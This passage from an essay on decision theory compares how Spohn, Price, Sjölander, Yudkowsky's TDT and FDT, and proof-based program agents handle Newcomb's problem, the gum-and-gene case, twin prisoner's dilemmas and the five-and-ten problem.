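His argument is easiest to follow in the toxin puzzle, which Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow. The toxin would make you feel awful for a few hours but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner checks your intention at midnight, and the reward doesn't depend on whether you drink. By noon you will have no reason to drink, because the scan will be over. You can see this now, so it seems that you can't form the intention.

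Spohn attributes this conclusion to leaving the decision off the graph. Decision theorists usually draw acts and events, but not the state of mind that leads to the act. Spohn adds a variable for that state of mind, the *decision situation*, which is the whole set of beliefs and desires that ends in an intention. If you make up your mind before midnight, your decision situation causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking. Deciding to drink is then clearly better, because $10,000 outweighs a few hours of sickness. Being decided, in Spohn's sense, includes refusing to reopen the question, so at noon you drink.

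In Newcomb's problem the forecast takes the place of the scanner's reading. The agent proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a *reflexive* graph, which includes its own decision situation. The decision situation is the only direct cause of the choice, and it also causes the forecast.
2. The agent locates itself at that decision situation, and knows for certain what it believes and wants there.
3. A prediction of what it will do is no help in working out what to do, so it deletes the decision situation from the graph. The choice and the forecast have lost their common cause, and the agent draws an arrow between them to keep a record of it.
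4. Such an arrow would normally run from the earlier event to the later one, here from the forecast to the choice. But a causal reasoner removes every arrow into its own act, so this one would vanish. Spohn therefore has the agent draw the arrow from the choice back to the forecast.
5. The agent calculates the expected value of each act on the graph that remains. The values match those for setting the disposition, so the agent takes one box.

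Spohn calls the backward arrow a "shadow arrow" and says it represents a common cause that no longer appears on the graph. It doesn't mean that the choice changes the past.

The agent doesn't choose its beliefs and desires the way it chooses a box, so it is not obvious why it may optimise over its own decision situation. Part of Spohn's answer is that a rational agent that predicts its later acts from the beliefs and desires it expects to have is doing much the same thing as forming a plan, because the decision rule already determines which act each decision situation leads to.

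Spohn spends the rest of his answer defending the backward arrow. A decision can have side effects before the act, like the scanner's reading, or after it. He sees no reason to treat the two differently, because the decision causes both. So if the agent keeps an arrow from its act to a later side effect, it should also keep one to an earlier side effect.

But an ordinary causal reasoner also treats early and late side effects of the decision alike. It keeps neither arrow, because on the full graph changing the act alone affects neither kind. To prefer Spohn's procedure, we would need a reason to think that a deliberating agent settles its whole decision situation and not only its act. The toxin puzzle gives one, since the scientist asks for the decision itself and you have until midnight to make it.

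Players in Newcomb's problem usually have no chance to commit to one-boxing before the prediction. They may hear about the boxes only after the predictor has filled them. Spohn replies that such a player may have been committed to one-boxing all along, and may discover this by deliberating. Similarly, you have long believed that there are no polar bears in Africa, though you may never have considered it. He admits that such a commitment sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different one. In his version of the problem, players have plenty of time to think, with pencil and paper, after the contents are fixed.

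Neal's objection seems strong for people. It is weaker for a deterministic computer program, because the code may fix what the program will do long before it hears about the boxes. Spohn's variable, however, represents beliefs and desires about a particular choice, which the program doesn't have until it hears about that choice. A variable for the output of the computation would be a further addition to the graph.

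### Adding knowledge that isn't causal

Poellinger (2013) replies to Spohn in *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox* with a different addition. He keeps ordinary causal models, in the form of Bayes nets, but adds non-causal knowledge to them. He calls the result a causal knowledge pattern, and he too arrives at one-boxing.

A thermometer with two scales reads 212 degrees Fahrenheit whenever it reads 100 degrees Celsius, though neither reading causes the other. Someone who heats water until the Celsius reading is 100 also fixes the Fahrenheit reading. An intervention on a variable cuts the arrows from its usual causes, but it would be a mistake to cut the link between the two readings as well. If an agent connects its choice to the forecast by a link of this kind, then setting the choice also fixes the forecast, and the agent takes one box.

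It is hard to say when the agent may add the link. Celsius and Fahrenheit readings match by definition, whereas a predictor who is right 99% of the time has to examine people and is sometimes wrong. If a strong correlation were enough, an agent could add the same link between chewing gum and the gene for abscesses, and would then avoid gum. So the agent must already know which correlations would survive its own intervention, which is what it hoped to learn from the graph.

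### Does acting further up the graph mean giving up gum?

We can add the decision to the graph for the gum story too. The gene influences the decision, the decision leads to chewing, and the gene and the chewing both affect the abscesses. The decision affects the abscesses only through chewing.

An agent who sets her decision cuts the arrow from the gene to that decision, so her probability of carrying the gene stays the same whatever she decides. If that probability is 50%, her risk of fatal abscesses is 48.5% if she decides to chew gum and 55% if she decides not to, so she chews. She would get the wrong answer only if she treated the gene itself as something she sets, but her conclusions about gum don't alter her genes.

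Spohn makes the same point with a gene that causes both lung cancer and a desire to smoke. He contrasts this with a perverse case in which the desire itself causes cancer, whether or not the person smokes. In that case he advises against smoking, because a rational person who knew the facts wouldn't have the desire. An ordinary causal reasoner who already had the desire would disagree, because giving up cigarettes wouldn't undo the harm.

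Acting on the decision therefore passes the gum test, but the reason it passes also limits how often it leads to one-boxing. Eells, who thought that self-knowledge would lead evidential reasoners to take both boxes, drew a graph for Newcomb's problem in which a hidden factor, playing the same role as the gene, influences both the player's decision and the forecast. An agent that sets its decision leaves the factor and the forecast unchanged, so it takes both boxes. Spohn agrees that this is right for Eells's graph, but he thinks that the predictor responds to the decision itself rather than to an earlier cause of the decision.

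Eells's graph is often the more plausible one for a predictor that someone could build today. Neal takes up a challenge from the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who had asked defenders of Newcomb's problem to describe a case fully and explain how a rational player could come to trust the predictor. EDT recommends one-boxing at accuracies barely above one half, so a predictor needs only modest statistical patterns. It might use a player's age, grades or place of birth, or even a crude measurement such as head size, though it may also examine the brain.

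Neal assumes that the predictor belongs to the physical world and can't see the future, and that it is about equally accurate for one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal also assumes that nothing a player knows, including how her deliberation is going, gives her a reason to revise her estimate of that accuracy. This last assumption rules out the kind of introspection that led Huttegger's evidential reasoner to take both boxes, so EDT and CDT still conflict.

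Neal argues for taking both boxes in these realistic cases. He supports this with a simpler "impersonal" Newcomb problem, which is meant to connect the causal intuitions of everyday decisions to the standard case. He thinks that deciding whether to vote in a large election is closer to the impersonal problem, and that CDT is right there too. But he argues that a nearly perfect predictor would have to simulate the player's thoughts, and that CDT would then recommend one-boxing because the player might be the simulation. This conclusion depends on what the player believes about its own identity, and doesn't require changing where a causal reasoner acts on the graph.

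### What can the predictor's record show?

An agent that wants to know which graph applies might begin with the predictor's record. Suppose that 495 of the 500 people who took one box found the million, and 5 of the 500 who took both did. The agent can't tell from these choices and contents alone whether the predictor relies on the players' genes and childhood, reads decisions they have already reached, or sees the future.

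Knowing the players' genes and childhoods would help. If the predictor uses only these, then among players who match in both, those who decide to one-box will find the million no more often than those who decide to two-box. If the predictor reads decisions, the one-boxers will still find it more often. This comparison applies the general principle that once we know a variable's direct causes in a causal graph, only its effects give us more information about it. The comparison works only if players with the same background sometimes decide differently.

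An experiment would be more direct. Before the predictor examines anyone, a researcher could split the players at random and persuade one half to become one-boxers and the other half to become two-boxers. A predictor that reads decisions with 99% accuracy will fill the box for 99% of the persuaded one-boxers and 1% of the persuaded two-boxers. A predictor that relies on genes and childhood will fill it equally often for both groups.

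In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, the statistician Arvid Sjölander (2026) uses an imaginary experiment of this kind to compare decision theories. His graph has an arrow from a player's decision theory to the forecast, because the theory affects eye movements, body language or brain activity that the predictor may notice. Background factors such as age, sex and education can influence the theory, the act and the forecast. No arrow runs from the act to the forecast. He then imagines a policy-maker who can make a whole population follow one theory, perhaps through education, and wants the highest average payoff.

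Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing when everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability when everyone follows EDT. Under CDT, each player gets $1,000 more from the open box than under EDT, but on average Δ × $1,000,000 less from the closed one. So CDT gives the higher average payoff only if Δ is below 0.001.

| How the predictor responds to the change of theory | Δ | Better theory for the policy-maker |
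|---|---|---|
| It doesn't respond | 0 | CDT, by $1,000 |
| It notices very slightly | 0.001 | Neither |
| It stays 99% accurate | 0.98 | EDT, by $979,000 |

Sjölander assumes that the players correctly estimate the averages their theories require, and that the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing. He also assumes that two theories produce the same forecasts if they lead everyone to choose the same way. Under his own proposal, personal decision theory, each agent maximises her own payoff instead of the population's average. He proves that this is optimal when a theory affects payoffs only through the acts it recommends. In Newcomb's problem a theory can also affect payoffs through the forecast, so the proof doesn't apply. Personal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, and its followers earn the same as CDT's.

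The CDT agents in this model take both boxes even when Δ is 0.98, which is the most important result for the "wrong graph" claim. They can have a correct graph, including the arrow from their own decision theory to the forecast, but they still ask what their act would cause. Only the policy-maker, who can set the theory, has a causal reason to prefer one-boxing.

### Letting a coin decide

Persuading players before the examination is an intervention on their dispositions. To intervene on the choice itself, we could flip a coin after the predictor has filled the boxes and have the player take one box on heads and both on tails. In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), the philosopher Huw Price uses such random assignment to divide Newcomb problems into two kinds.

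If the predictor foresees the coin with 99% accuracy, players whose coin lands heads average $990,000 and the others average $11,000. If the predictor can't foresee the coin, the choice and the contents are no longer correlated. If it then fills half the boxes, heads averages $500,000 and tails $501,000. Price expects both camps to accept these averages, though they disagree about what a player should choose. He also thinks that any predictor we could build by plausibly extending present methods would be very bad at predicting random choices.

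If the contents still match the choice when a coin decides it, then by the usual standards of experiment, the choice causes the contents. When researchers assign a drug at random and the patients who take it recover more often, they conclude that the drug works. Interventionist accounts of causation define X as a cause of Y if setting X from outside, by a means that has no other connection with Y, would change the probability of Y. Here the coin sets the choice, and switching from two boxes to one raises the probability of a full box from 1% to 99%.

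A causalist will reply that the predictor may have worked out how the coin would land from the way it lay on the player's thumb. The coin's earlier state would then be a common cause of the choice and the contents, and the toss wouldn't count as a proper intervention. We can try to avoid this by replacing the coin with radioactive decay, which many physicists think has no earlier cause. If the contents still matched the choice, no common cause would be left to explain it, and we would have to consider an arrow from the choice back to the contents. Price accepts that nobody can be sure a random device has no hidden cause, or that using it leaves the predictor undisturbed. In Nozick's original version, the predictor also penalises players who choose at random, which would spoil the test.

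The two experiments together distinguish the three predictors with identical records:

| What the predictor relies on | Does the match survive random persuasion before the examination? | Does it survive a coin toss after the boxes are filled? |
|---|---|---|
| Genes and childhood | No | No |
| A decision already made | Yes | No |
| A view of the future | Yes | Yes |

If the predictor can see the future, an ordinary causal reasoner could discover one-boxing with no special component, as long as it considers causes that come later than their effects. After enough coin trials it would draw an arrow from the choice to the contents, just as it would for a drug, and taking one box would then be the right choice under CDT. But this is a different problem from the one that divides philosophers. Nozick declined to consider influence backwards in time, and Neal's conditions also exclude a predictor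 that sees the future.

The predictor that reads decisions is closer to the usual story, and here Spohn and Price disagree. Spohn's reflexive graph has an arrow from the decision to the forecast, so he would take one box. Price ignores any correlation that would disappear if the player chose at random, so he would take both.

### Price on what causal beliefs are for

Price has a general reason for trusting the coin test. He thinks the point of causal beliefs is to tell us which outcomes our acts are evidence for. He proposes that an outcome depends causally on an act when an expert advising the agent, and taking the standpoint of someone still deciding whether to act, would treat the act as evidence about the outcome. On this proposal, causal and evidential reasoning never conflict as long as the agent judges the evidence correctly.

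Price still recommends chewing the gum, because he thinks the deliberating agent should not regard chewing as evidence that she has the gene. If she could find out a fact before deciding, she could choose in a way that broke any supposed correlation between that fact and her choice. Among people who decide by flipping a coin, those who chew would carry the gene as often as those who abstain. The same reasoning leads Price to recommend taking both boxes against a realistic predictor and one box against a seer.

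Price supports the verdict about seers with an analogy to chance. Suppose you may bet on a fair coin, and a correct bet pays $100 on heads or $50 on tails. Betting on heads has an expected value of $50, and betting on tails $25. Then a reliable source with a crystal ball tells you that when you bet, the coin lands tails 99% of the time. Betting on heads is now worth $1, and betting on tails $49.50. Lewis, though a two-boxer, thought that someone with such information should follow it rather than the coin's known chances. Price asks why Lewis should not do the same with causes.

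Causalists reply that the betting game differs from Newcomb's problem. In the betting game, someone who wins on tails would have won nothing by betting on heads, but causalists say a one-boxer who finds the million would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. Price denies this when the predictor is a seer. If her choice counts as a cause of the contents, she would have had only $1,000 if she had taken both boxes. He says anyone may keep the old meaning of "cause", but should then admit that causes are a poor guide to action in such a strange world.

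Price admits that some cases remain unclear. If the closed box is transparent, a player can look inside and then do the opposite of what the seer foresaw. It is hard to see how she could believe both that the seer is accurate and that she is free to choose, so this may not be a decision.

The analogy is persuasive when the coin test would show a match, because we would accept that result as evidence of causation anywhere else. But a predictor that reads decisions fails the test, so the analogy gives an ordinary reasoner no reason to take one box when facing that predictor.

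### Is a deliberate choice an intervention?

Glymour and Meek argue in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994) that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced, because the two sides are calculating different probabilities. EDT uses the probability of the million given the event that the player takes one box, while CDT uses the probability given an action that brings that event about.

In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), Wolfgang Schwarz attributes to Glymour and Meek the view that everyone should calculate expected values from conditional probabilities, as EDT does. On this view, people who disagree about Newcomb's problem disagree about whether the choice is an intervention, not about the rule for choosing. For example, researchers running a trial may intervene by paying some people to take a drug. The payment gives them a reason to take it that is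 unrelated to how much they care about their health, so caring about health can't explain any difference in the results.

Huber's *Intervening is Conditioning* makes the related formal point that the probabilities after an intervention can be considered conditional probabilities of a certain kind. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) returns to Glymour and Meek's proposal and extends it to cases with crystal balls and time travellers. So the two camps need not differ in their formula for expected value.

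A choice decided by a coin toss counts as an intervention, unless the predictor has some connection to the coin. A deliberate choice is a harder case because it comes from the character the predictor examined. A reasoner that knows it is a physical system with a history might well doubt that any of its choices are interventions. It would then condition on taking one box, expect $990,000 and leave the $1,000 behind.

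But if it is consistent, it must treat chewing gum the same way. A reasoner that conditioned on chewing would go by the pooled death rates and give up gum, unless it had already learned about the gene from a craving. If it instead treats every act as an intervention, it chews the gum and takes both boxes.

To chew gum and take one box without relying on a craving, the reasoner has to intervene on its decision. The intervention removes the gene's effect on the decision but keeps the decision's effect on the forecast. Spohn's procedure has this result, and it improves on applying EDT to the pooled death rates.

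A causal graph that includes the agent's disposition still needs a special addition to produce one-boxing. The disposition variable itself is ordinary, because people need it to deal with one another. But everyday causal decisions don't require an agent to act as if it were setting its disposition after someone else has already responded to it. Someone must add that instruction, either as a rule about where to intervene or as a backward arrow with the same effect. The addition changes how the agent uses its graph instead of changing the formula for expected value.

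Studying the predictor would not lead an ordinary reasoner to make this addition either. The reasoner can use one correct graph to work out what would follow from a different act and what would follow from a different disposition. Both answers are true, and better data would make both more precise, but the reasoner cannot learn from the data which of the two it should act on.

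## Does reasoning about one's own algorithm require a new decision rule?

A reasoner that is a computer program could also add a variable to its graph for the program's output, as timeless decision theory (TDT) does. The predictor may have run the same program earlier, or worked out what it returns in some other way. The output then bears on both the forecast and the choice, although it isn't an event with a place and a date.

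### Two calculators

Yudkowsky illustrates the variable with two calculators, one in Mongolia and one at Neptune, both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected them transistor by transistor, but you haven't done the multiplication. A reliable source tells you that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168, and you think each is 50% likely.

If the machines were rolling dice and you knew their starting states completely, seeing one result would give you no information about the other. With the calculators, you know what appears at Neptune as soon as you read the display in Mongolia, though no signal has passed between them. A graph that contained only the machines' physical states would wrongly make the displays independent once you knew both calculators' starting states, and so give a 25% chance that Mongolia shows 669,186 while Neptune shows 669,168. Someone who believed that would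 pay $20 for a bet that wins $100 if it happens, and would lose the $20 every time.

Yudkowsky therefore adds a node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. The arrows describe how uncertainty about a calculation behaves, not physical influence. A reasoner that already knew every consequence of its beliefs would not need them.

A causal reasoner has a good reason to add this node, since it would lose bets on the calculators without it, and those bets involve no predictor. An agent that checks one computer's answer against another's already relies on something like this node, so the node may not be very unusual.

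### How TDT chooses

TDT also has the agent treat its own decision as the output of a computation. Yudkowsky's example is Andy, a person whose mind runs on a computer. At seven in the morning the predictor copies Andy and his surroundings, puts the copy through Newcomb's problem, and fills the closed box if the copy takes one box. At eight Andy himself chooses. He and the copy hear the same recording, which says that the predictor has already acted. Andy then reasons as follows:

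1. He draws a node for the output of his decision computation.
2. He draws an arrow from this node to the copy's choice, which settles the forecast and the contents of the closed box. He draws another arrow from the node to his own act at eight.
3. He supposes that the output is "take one box". The copy then took one box and so does he, which gives him $1,000,000.
4. He supposes that the output is "take both". The copy then took both, the closed box is empty, and he gets $1,000.
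5. He returns the output with the better result, so he takes one box.

The copy went through the same steps at seven, which is why the million is there.

The predictor can predict Andy's choice without repeating every step of his thinking. Similarly, anyone who knows the formula can find that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050 without adding them one by one. The predictor might simulate Andy in rooms with walls of every colour except green, the colour of his real room. If 999 in 1,000 simulated Andys take one box, the predictor can be nearly sure that the real Andy will too, because the colour of the walls doesn't affect his choice.

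For a fallible predictor, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast and attaches a probability to it. The two outputs then have the same expected values that EDT gives the two acts. He points the arrow this way because changing Andy's computation would change the forecast, but not vice versa. He admits that this is somewhat ad hoc, and that graphs of this type are poorly suited to uncertainty about mathematics. He also postponed a formal statement of the whole procedure, and a reader in *Open Thread September, Part 3* complained that it never appeared.

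### Why TDT still chews the gum

The gum case may not call for the same treatment. People with the gene tend to decide alike, but Yudkowsky questions whether that pattern could last. In a population of causal reasoners, everyone would start chewing gum once the research came out, and chewing would no longer be evidence of the gene.

To keep the correlation, he supposes that people without the gene decide by a computation E, a simple form of EDT, which returns "avoid gum". Carriers decide by another computation, X, which returns "chew gum". The gene affects which computation a person runs but not what either computation returns, just as the owner of a calculator doesn't affect the product of 678 and 987. So the graph has no arrow from the gene to the output of E or X.

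Suppose Louie, who carries the gene, considers what would happen if X returned "avoid gum". Everyone who runs X would then avoid gum, but they would all still have the gene, and 99% of them would die of abscesses instead of 89%. Avoiding gum would also stop being a sign of good genes, because carriers would avoid it too, so Louie chews. As in Spohn's models, the agent sets a variable that lies between the gene and the act.

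### A prisoner's dilemma against a copy

TDT also gives unusual advice in the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. The version in Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, has the police arrest a woman called Twinky and her clone, who decides exactly as she does. Each can confess or stay silent, and neither cares what happens to the other. Twinky's sentence depends on both choices:

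| | Clone stays silent | Clone confesses |
|---|---|---|
| Twinky stays silent | 1 year | 10 years |
| Twinky confesses | No prison | 5 years |

By causal reasoning, Twinky should confess, because her choice has no effect on her clone's and confessing shortens her own sentence whatever the clone does. The clone reasons the same way, so both confess and each serves five years.

If Twinky follows TDT, she draws one node for the output of the computation that she and the clone share. If the output is "confess", both confess and she serves five years. If it is "stay silent", both stay silent and she serves only one, so she stays silent.

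The clone need not be an exact copy for this to work. If it matches her choice with probability m, silence means an expected 10 − 9m years in prison and confession means 5m. Silence is better when m is above 10/14, or about 71%. At 99%, the expected sentence is 1.09 years for silence and 4.95 years for confession.

A participant in the 2010 thread thought you should obviously cooperate with an exact copy of yourself, and concluded that CDT with this exception is simply better than CDT. But an ordinary causal reasoner can already be certain that its copy will make the same choice, predict that both will confess, and still find that confessing is the better act. The exception would therefore have to change how the reasoner uses its knowledge of the copy.

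### What FDT changed

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky later set out with Nate Soares, has the same aim as TDT but states the supposition in terms of a mathematical function that takes a decision problem and returns a choice. The agent asks what would happen if the function returned each possible choice for the agent's current problem. As Schwarz explains, this supposition covers more than the agent's present act. If FDT recommended two-boxing, every follower of FDT who ever faced the problem would two-box, and a good predictor would have known it.

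FDT has surprising results when the agent already knows what the predictor did. An agent following FDT leaves the thousand even if it can see the million. It also refuses to pay a blackmailer $1 to keep a ruinous secret, because people who are known to refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz thinks this is insane, because the threat has already been made and the agent can't choose not to have been threatened.

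The philosopher William MacAskill gives a more extreme case in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. You must take one of two open boxes. The left one contains a bomb that will burn you to death if you take it, and the right one is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, long dead, simulated you and put the bomb in the left box only because she foresaw that you would take the right one. She made one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note explaining all this. FDT recommends the left box because, if your algorithm returned "left", the simulation would have returned it too, and there would be no bomb.

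A defender can say that someone disposed to take the left box will almost never find a bomb there and will nearly always save $100. As in Parfit's desert case, a causalist can accept that this is a reason to want the disposition beforehand but deny that it is a reason to take the left box.

### An agent with no causal model

Around the time that the 2010 commenter asked about a special ingredient, a LessWrong user called cousin_it had already described an agent that one-boxes without a causal graph. The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* grew out of TDT by way of updateless decision theory, a related proposal by Wei Dai. It is a program, agent(), inside a larger program, world(), whose output is the amount of money the agent receives. Here is Newcomb's problem in this form, with clearer variable names and with 1 standing for one-boxing and 2 for two-boxing:

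```
def world():
    open_box = 1000
    closed_box = 0 if agent() == 2 else 1000000
    return closed_box + (open_box if agent() == 2 else 0)
```

The program runs agent() once to make the forecast and again to make the choice. The agent reads this code and searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of statements of the form "if agent() returns A, then world() returns U". Of the statements it proves, it picks the one with the largest U and returns that statement's A.

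The agent needs two short proofs. If agent() returns 1, the closed box holds 1,000,000, the last line adds nothing, and the world returns 1,000,000. If agent() returns 2, the closed box holds 0, the last line adds 1,000, and the world returns 1,000. The agent compares the two results and returns 1.

The second statement begins with something false, because the agent doesn't return 2. In ordinary logic, a conditional with a false first half is true whatever its second half is, so "if the agent two-boxes, it gets a billion dollars" is also true. But the agent can't prove this conditional as long as its proof system proves only truths. If it found a proof, it would return 2, the world would return 1,000, and the conditional would be false. The agent can't use this argument itself to rule out further proofs, because it can't prove that its own proof system is consistent.

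The same agent chooses correctly in ordinary problems. If the third line of the program put 1,000,000 in the closed box without running agent(), the agent would prove that one-boxing yields 1,000,000 and two-boxing yields 1,001,000, so it would take both boxes.

Its designer had to give it the following:

- the source code of the world, in which the forecast is already a call to agent()
- its own source code
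- the rule that it should return the act with the largest proven payoff

The world's source code supplies most of the solution, because whoever wrote the forecast as a call to agent() had already discovered how the predictor works and put it in a form the agent can use. When a commenter asked what the agent adds to a simpler method, which replaces every call to agent() with a fixed number and keeps the number that gives the highest payoff, cousin_it admitted that it wasn't much. The agent does better than the simpler method if the world runs a differently written program that provably returns the same value, because the agent can recognize the match. The post was meant to show that a program with perfect knowledge of itself can still consider acts it won't perform.

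The commenter who asked about special ingredients wasn't satisfied with this agent, because a brute-force search through known source code isn't much like reasoning from evidence. The agent also doesn't follow CDT, since it rates an act by what logically follows if the program returns it and ignores whether one call to agent() causes the other.

### The five-and-ten problem

Proofs about one's own behaviour can go wrong in much simpler problems. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), a survey of the difficulties facing agents that are part of the world they reason about, describes an agent choosing between a $5 note and a $10 note. The agent knows its own source code and that of its world, which pays it whatever amount it takes. It looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to one payoff and taking $10 leads to a lower one. If it finds such a proof, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes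 the $10.

It seems that no such proof could exist. But if the search runs long enough, the agent will always take the $5. Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". The argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose that P has a proof. The agent will find it and take the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the agent gets $5. The second half is also true, because the agent doesn't take the $10, and a conditional with a false first half counts as true.
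3. The agent can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P has a proof, P is true.
4. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb says that whenever a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement.
5. The agent therefore proves P and takes the $5.

The logic is correct, and more thought wouldn't help. The agent has proved that the $10 is worthless to it, but only because it won't take the $10. Agents that use probabilities have a similar problem. If an agent is certain that it won't take the $10, the probability of any payoff given that it takes the $10 is zero divided by zero.

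Demski and Garrabrant admit they cheated slightly by having the agent take the $5 when it finds a proof. The agent by cousin_it is better protected in this case, because if it could prove that it won't take the $10, it could also prove that taking the $10 yields a billion dollars, and it would take the $10. LessWrong users later added an explicit safeguard of this kind, in which an agent immediately performs any act it proves it won't perform.

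A comment on cousin_it's post points out that an agent can choose badly even if every if-then statement it accepts about its options is true. The statement it acts on must give the right payoff, because the agent performs that act. But nothing guarantees that the statements about other acts describe what would really have happened. Suppose act 1 pays 1,000 and act 2 pays 5. An agent that relied on a badly chosen source of probabilities might accept "if I perform act 1, I get 1" and "if I perform act 2, I get 5." It would perform act 2, and both statements would be true, the first only because the agent didn't perform act 1. So an agent that reasons about its own algorithm still needs some further standard for judging what its other options would have led to.

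### When do two processes run the same computation?

An agent that follows TDT or FDT also needs to know which events to vary along with its own output. MacAskill argues that there is often no fact about this. A foreign calculator might show a minus sign on exactly the answers where ours shows none. It is computing the negative of our calculator's answers if the sign means what it means to us, but it is running the same algorithm in a different notation if the sign marks positive numbers in that country. MacAskill thinks the physical machines don't settle which it is. Whether a predictor has run your algorithm, and therefore what FDT advises, would then depend on how somebody chooses to read the predictor's symbols.

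The notation may matter less than MacAskill suggests. On either reading, if the foreign calculator shows −5 for a sum, ours shows 5. The outputs have a fixed mathematical relation, so an agent can vary both together without deciding whether the algorithms are the same. But he also points out that on most accounts of physical computation, a single process runs many computations at once. Some part of the US economy might match FDT's algorithm under a suitable mapping. If it did, an agent that supposed a different output would also have to suppose a different economy. To exclude such matches, FDT needs an account of which mappings count, and it lacks one.

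MacAskill also objects that most predictors don't run anything like the player's algorithm. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take two. On the most natural reading of FDT, this link between nationality and choice is a mere correlation, so an FDT agent takes both boxes. MacAskill thinks this removes much of the reason for wanting FDT, since people's intuition in favour of one-boxing never depended on how the predictor works.

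Abram Demski suggested to him that FDT's defenders could accept two-boxing in these cases. That seems the better answer, because a predictor that relies on nationality is like the gene in the gum case. An agent that one-boxed to avoid looking English would be making the same mistake that EDT makes with the pooled death rates. Defenders who accept this have to give up the claim that FDT takes one box whenever the predictor is accurate.

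Borderline cases remain a problem for FDT. A process that merely correlates with the player's choice could become more like a reasoning predictor by small steps, and at some step FDT would switch from two boxes to one. MacAskill finds it implausible that such a tiny physical difference could matter. If dependence on the player's algorithm came in degrees, FDT would switch where the two options have equal value, as EDT does at an accuracy of 0.5005. But a theory doesn't allow for degrees if it treats any two processes as either running the same algorithm or not.

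### Supposing that a mathematical fact is false

If a program will return "one box", the supposition that it returns "both" is mathematically false, like the supposition that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares left open how to calculate what would follow from such a supposition. Schwarz, who refereed their paper for a philosophy journal, thinks nobody has a good model of these suppositions.

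When mathematicians suppose something false, as when they prove that there is no largest prime by assuming that there is one, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. An FDT agent that reasoned this way would conclude that if FDT recommended two-boxing, the closed box would be empty and would also contain a million dollars. Schwarz adds that the resulting numbers might not be probabilities, because an agent that is certain of basic arithmetic should be certain of everything arithmetic implies, including that its supposition is false.

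It is also unclear how much else should change when an agent supposes that FDT returns a different answer to this problem. If the agent doesn't hold FDT's answer to another problem fixed, it might choose an act in this problem because of advantages that a different act would bring in the other problem. MacAskill says that when he tries to imagine a world where a simple sum comes out differently, he imagines different laws of nature and no atoms, which isn't what FDT requires.

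Yudkowsky gave part of an answer in 2010. A deterministic agent that considers several options always considers some impossible ones, whatever its decision theory, but it doesn't know which ones are impossible while it is still deciding. It can be uncertain about its own output just as you can be uncertain whether two calculators doing the same calculation will show 669,186 or 669,168. You can still work out what one display would imply about the other without contradicting yourself. This works as long as the agent can't predict its decision with certainty. The five-and-ten problem shows how it may fail when the agent can.

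Schwarz wonders why the agent doesn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box. There could be agents of either kind, so this supposition would avoid the false mathematics. It amounts to using the disposition variable on an ordinary causal graph, but the agent would still need an instruction to rate dispositions instead of acts.

Some defenders of FDT answer that CDT must imagine impossible things too. In a deterministic world, the past and the laws already settle what the agent will do, so an agent that holds them fixed while it varies its act imagines a contradiction. A post called *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* replies that CDT doesn't require the agent to hold the initial conditions fixed, so the agent can suppose that they were different. This avoids the contradiction, but the forecast came from those same conditions, so a causal reasoner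 who lets them vary needs a reason to hold the forecast fixed. Elga's proof makes a similar difficulty for causalists precise.

### A more accurate model or a different rule?

Yudkowsky says that someone can use his diagrams to assign probabilities without accepting his decision rule, TDT. A causal reasoner can do this, and sometimes needs to. Suppose the predictor has filled the closed box for 63 of the last 100 players, and the player has a third option of taking both boxes and staking $100 on a bet that pays back $500 if the closed box is full. A reasoner that uses this record to put the chance of a full box at 63% expects to gain 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215 from the bet, so it accepts. But the predictor foresaw that the reasoner would take both boxes and left the closed one empty, so the reasoner loses its $100.

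To avoid such losses, the reasoner must model its own decision as something the predictor has worked out. It could discover this without help, as it could with the calculators. It would then refuse the bet but still take both boxes, because its choice of boxes never depended on that forecast.

Yudkowsky thinks a causal reasoner who stops here is inconsistent. He imagines Bob, who has watched a thousand games. When another player takes one box, Bob expects her to find the million. When his own turn comes, Bob cuts the arrows leading into his act in his causal graph and concludes that taking one box would get him nothing. Yudkowsky asks why Bob thinks he is a special case.

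Bob can fairly reply that he isn't making an exception for his own case, because he can use the same graph for himself and for everyone else. When a player takes one box, he infers that she found $1,000,000. If someone asks him what she would have had if she had taken both, he says $1,001,000. He asks the same kind of question about himself when he chooses, and he gives the same kind of answer.

Yudkowsky also objects that Bob imagines a world in which he and the predictor's simulation of him return different outputs from the same computation, which Bob knows is impossible. A causalist can avoid this by imagining that something outside the computation presses the button, such as a fault in the machine or a person the predictor didn't know about. Yudkowsky recognises this reply, and answers that TDT has the advantage that an agent can test its predictions by choosing differently once, out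 of curiosity. If Bob takes one box as an experiment, he will find the million, contrary to what he calculated. But a causalist will say that the predictor foresaw the experiment, and that only unforeseen interference would be a proper test. Yudkowsky accepts that no observation can settle the matter, because CDT, EDT and TDT disagree only about decisions that the agent doesn't make.

Whether TDT is a new rule depends partly on how we define CDT. Schwarz notes that many causalists define the value of an act by what would happen if the agent performed it. If TDT's followers believe that the closed box would be full if they took it alone, they are using the same formula with unusual beliefs about what would happen. Schwarz thinks that FDT doesn't fit this description, since in the blackmail case it favours refusing because of situations in which there is no threat to refuse. He also finds the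 beliefs implausible, because if an ordinary box is empty and you take it, you get an empty box. Under the definition of CDT used so far, TDT is a different rule even in Newcomb's problem, because Andy's act at eight causes nothing at seven.

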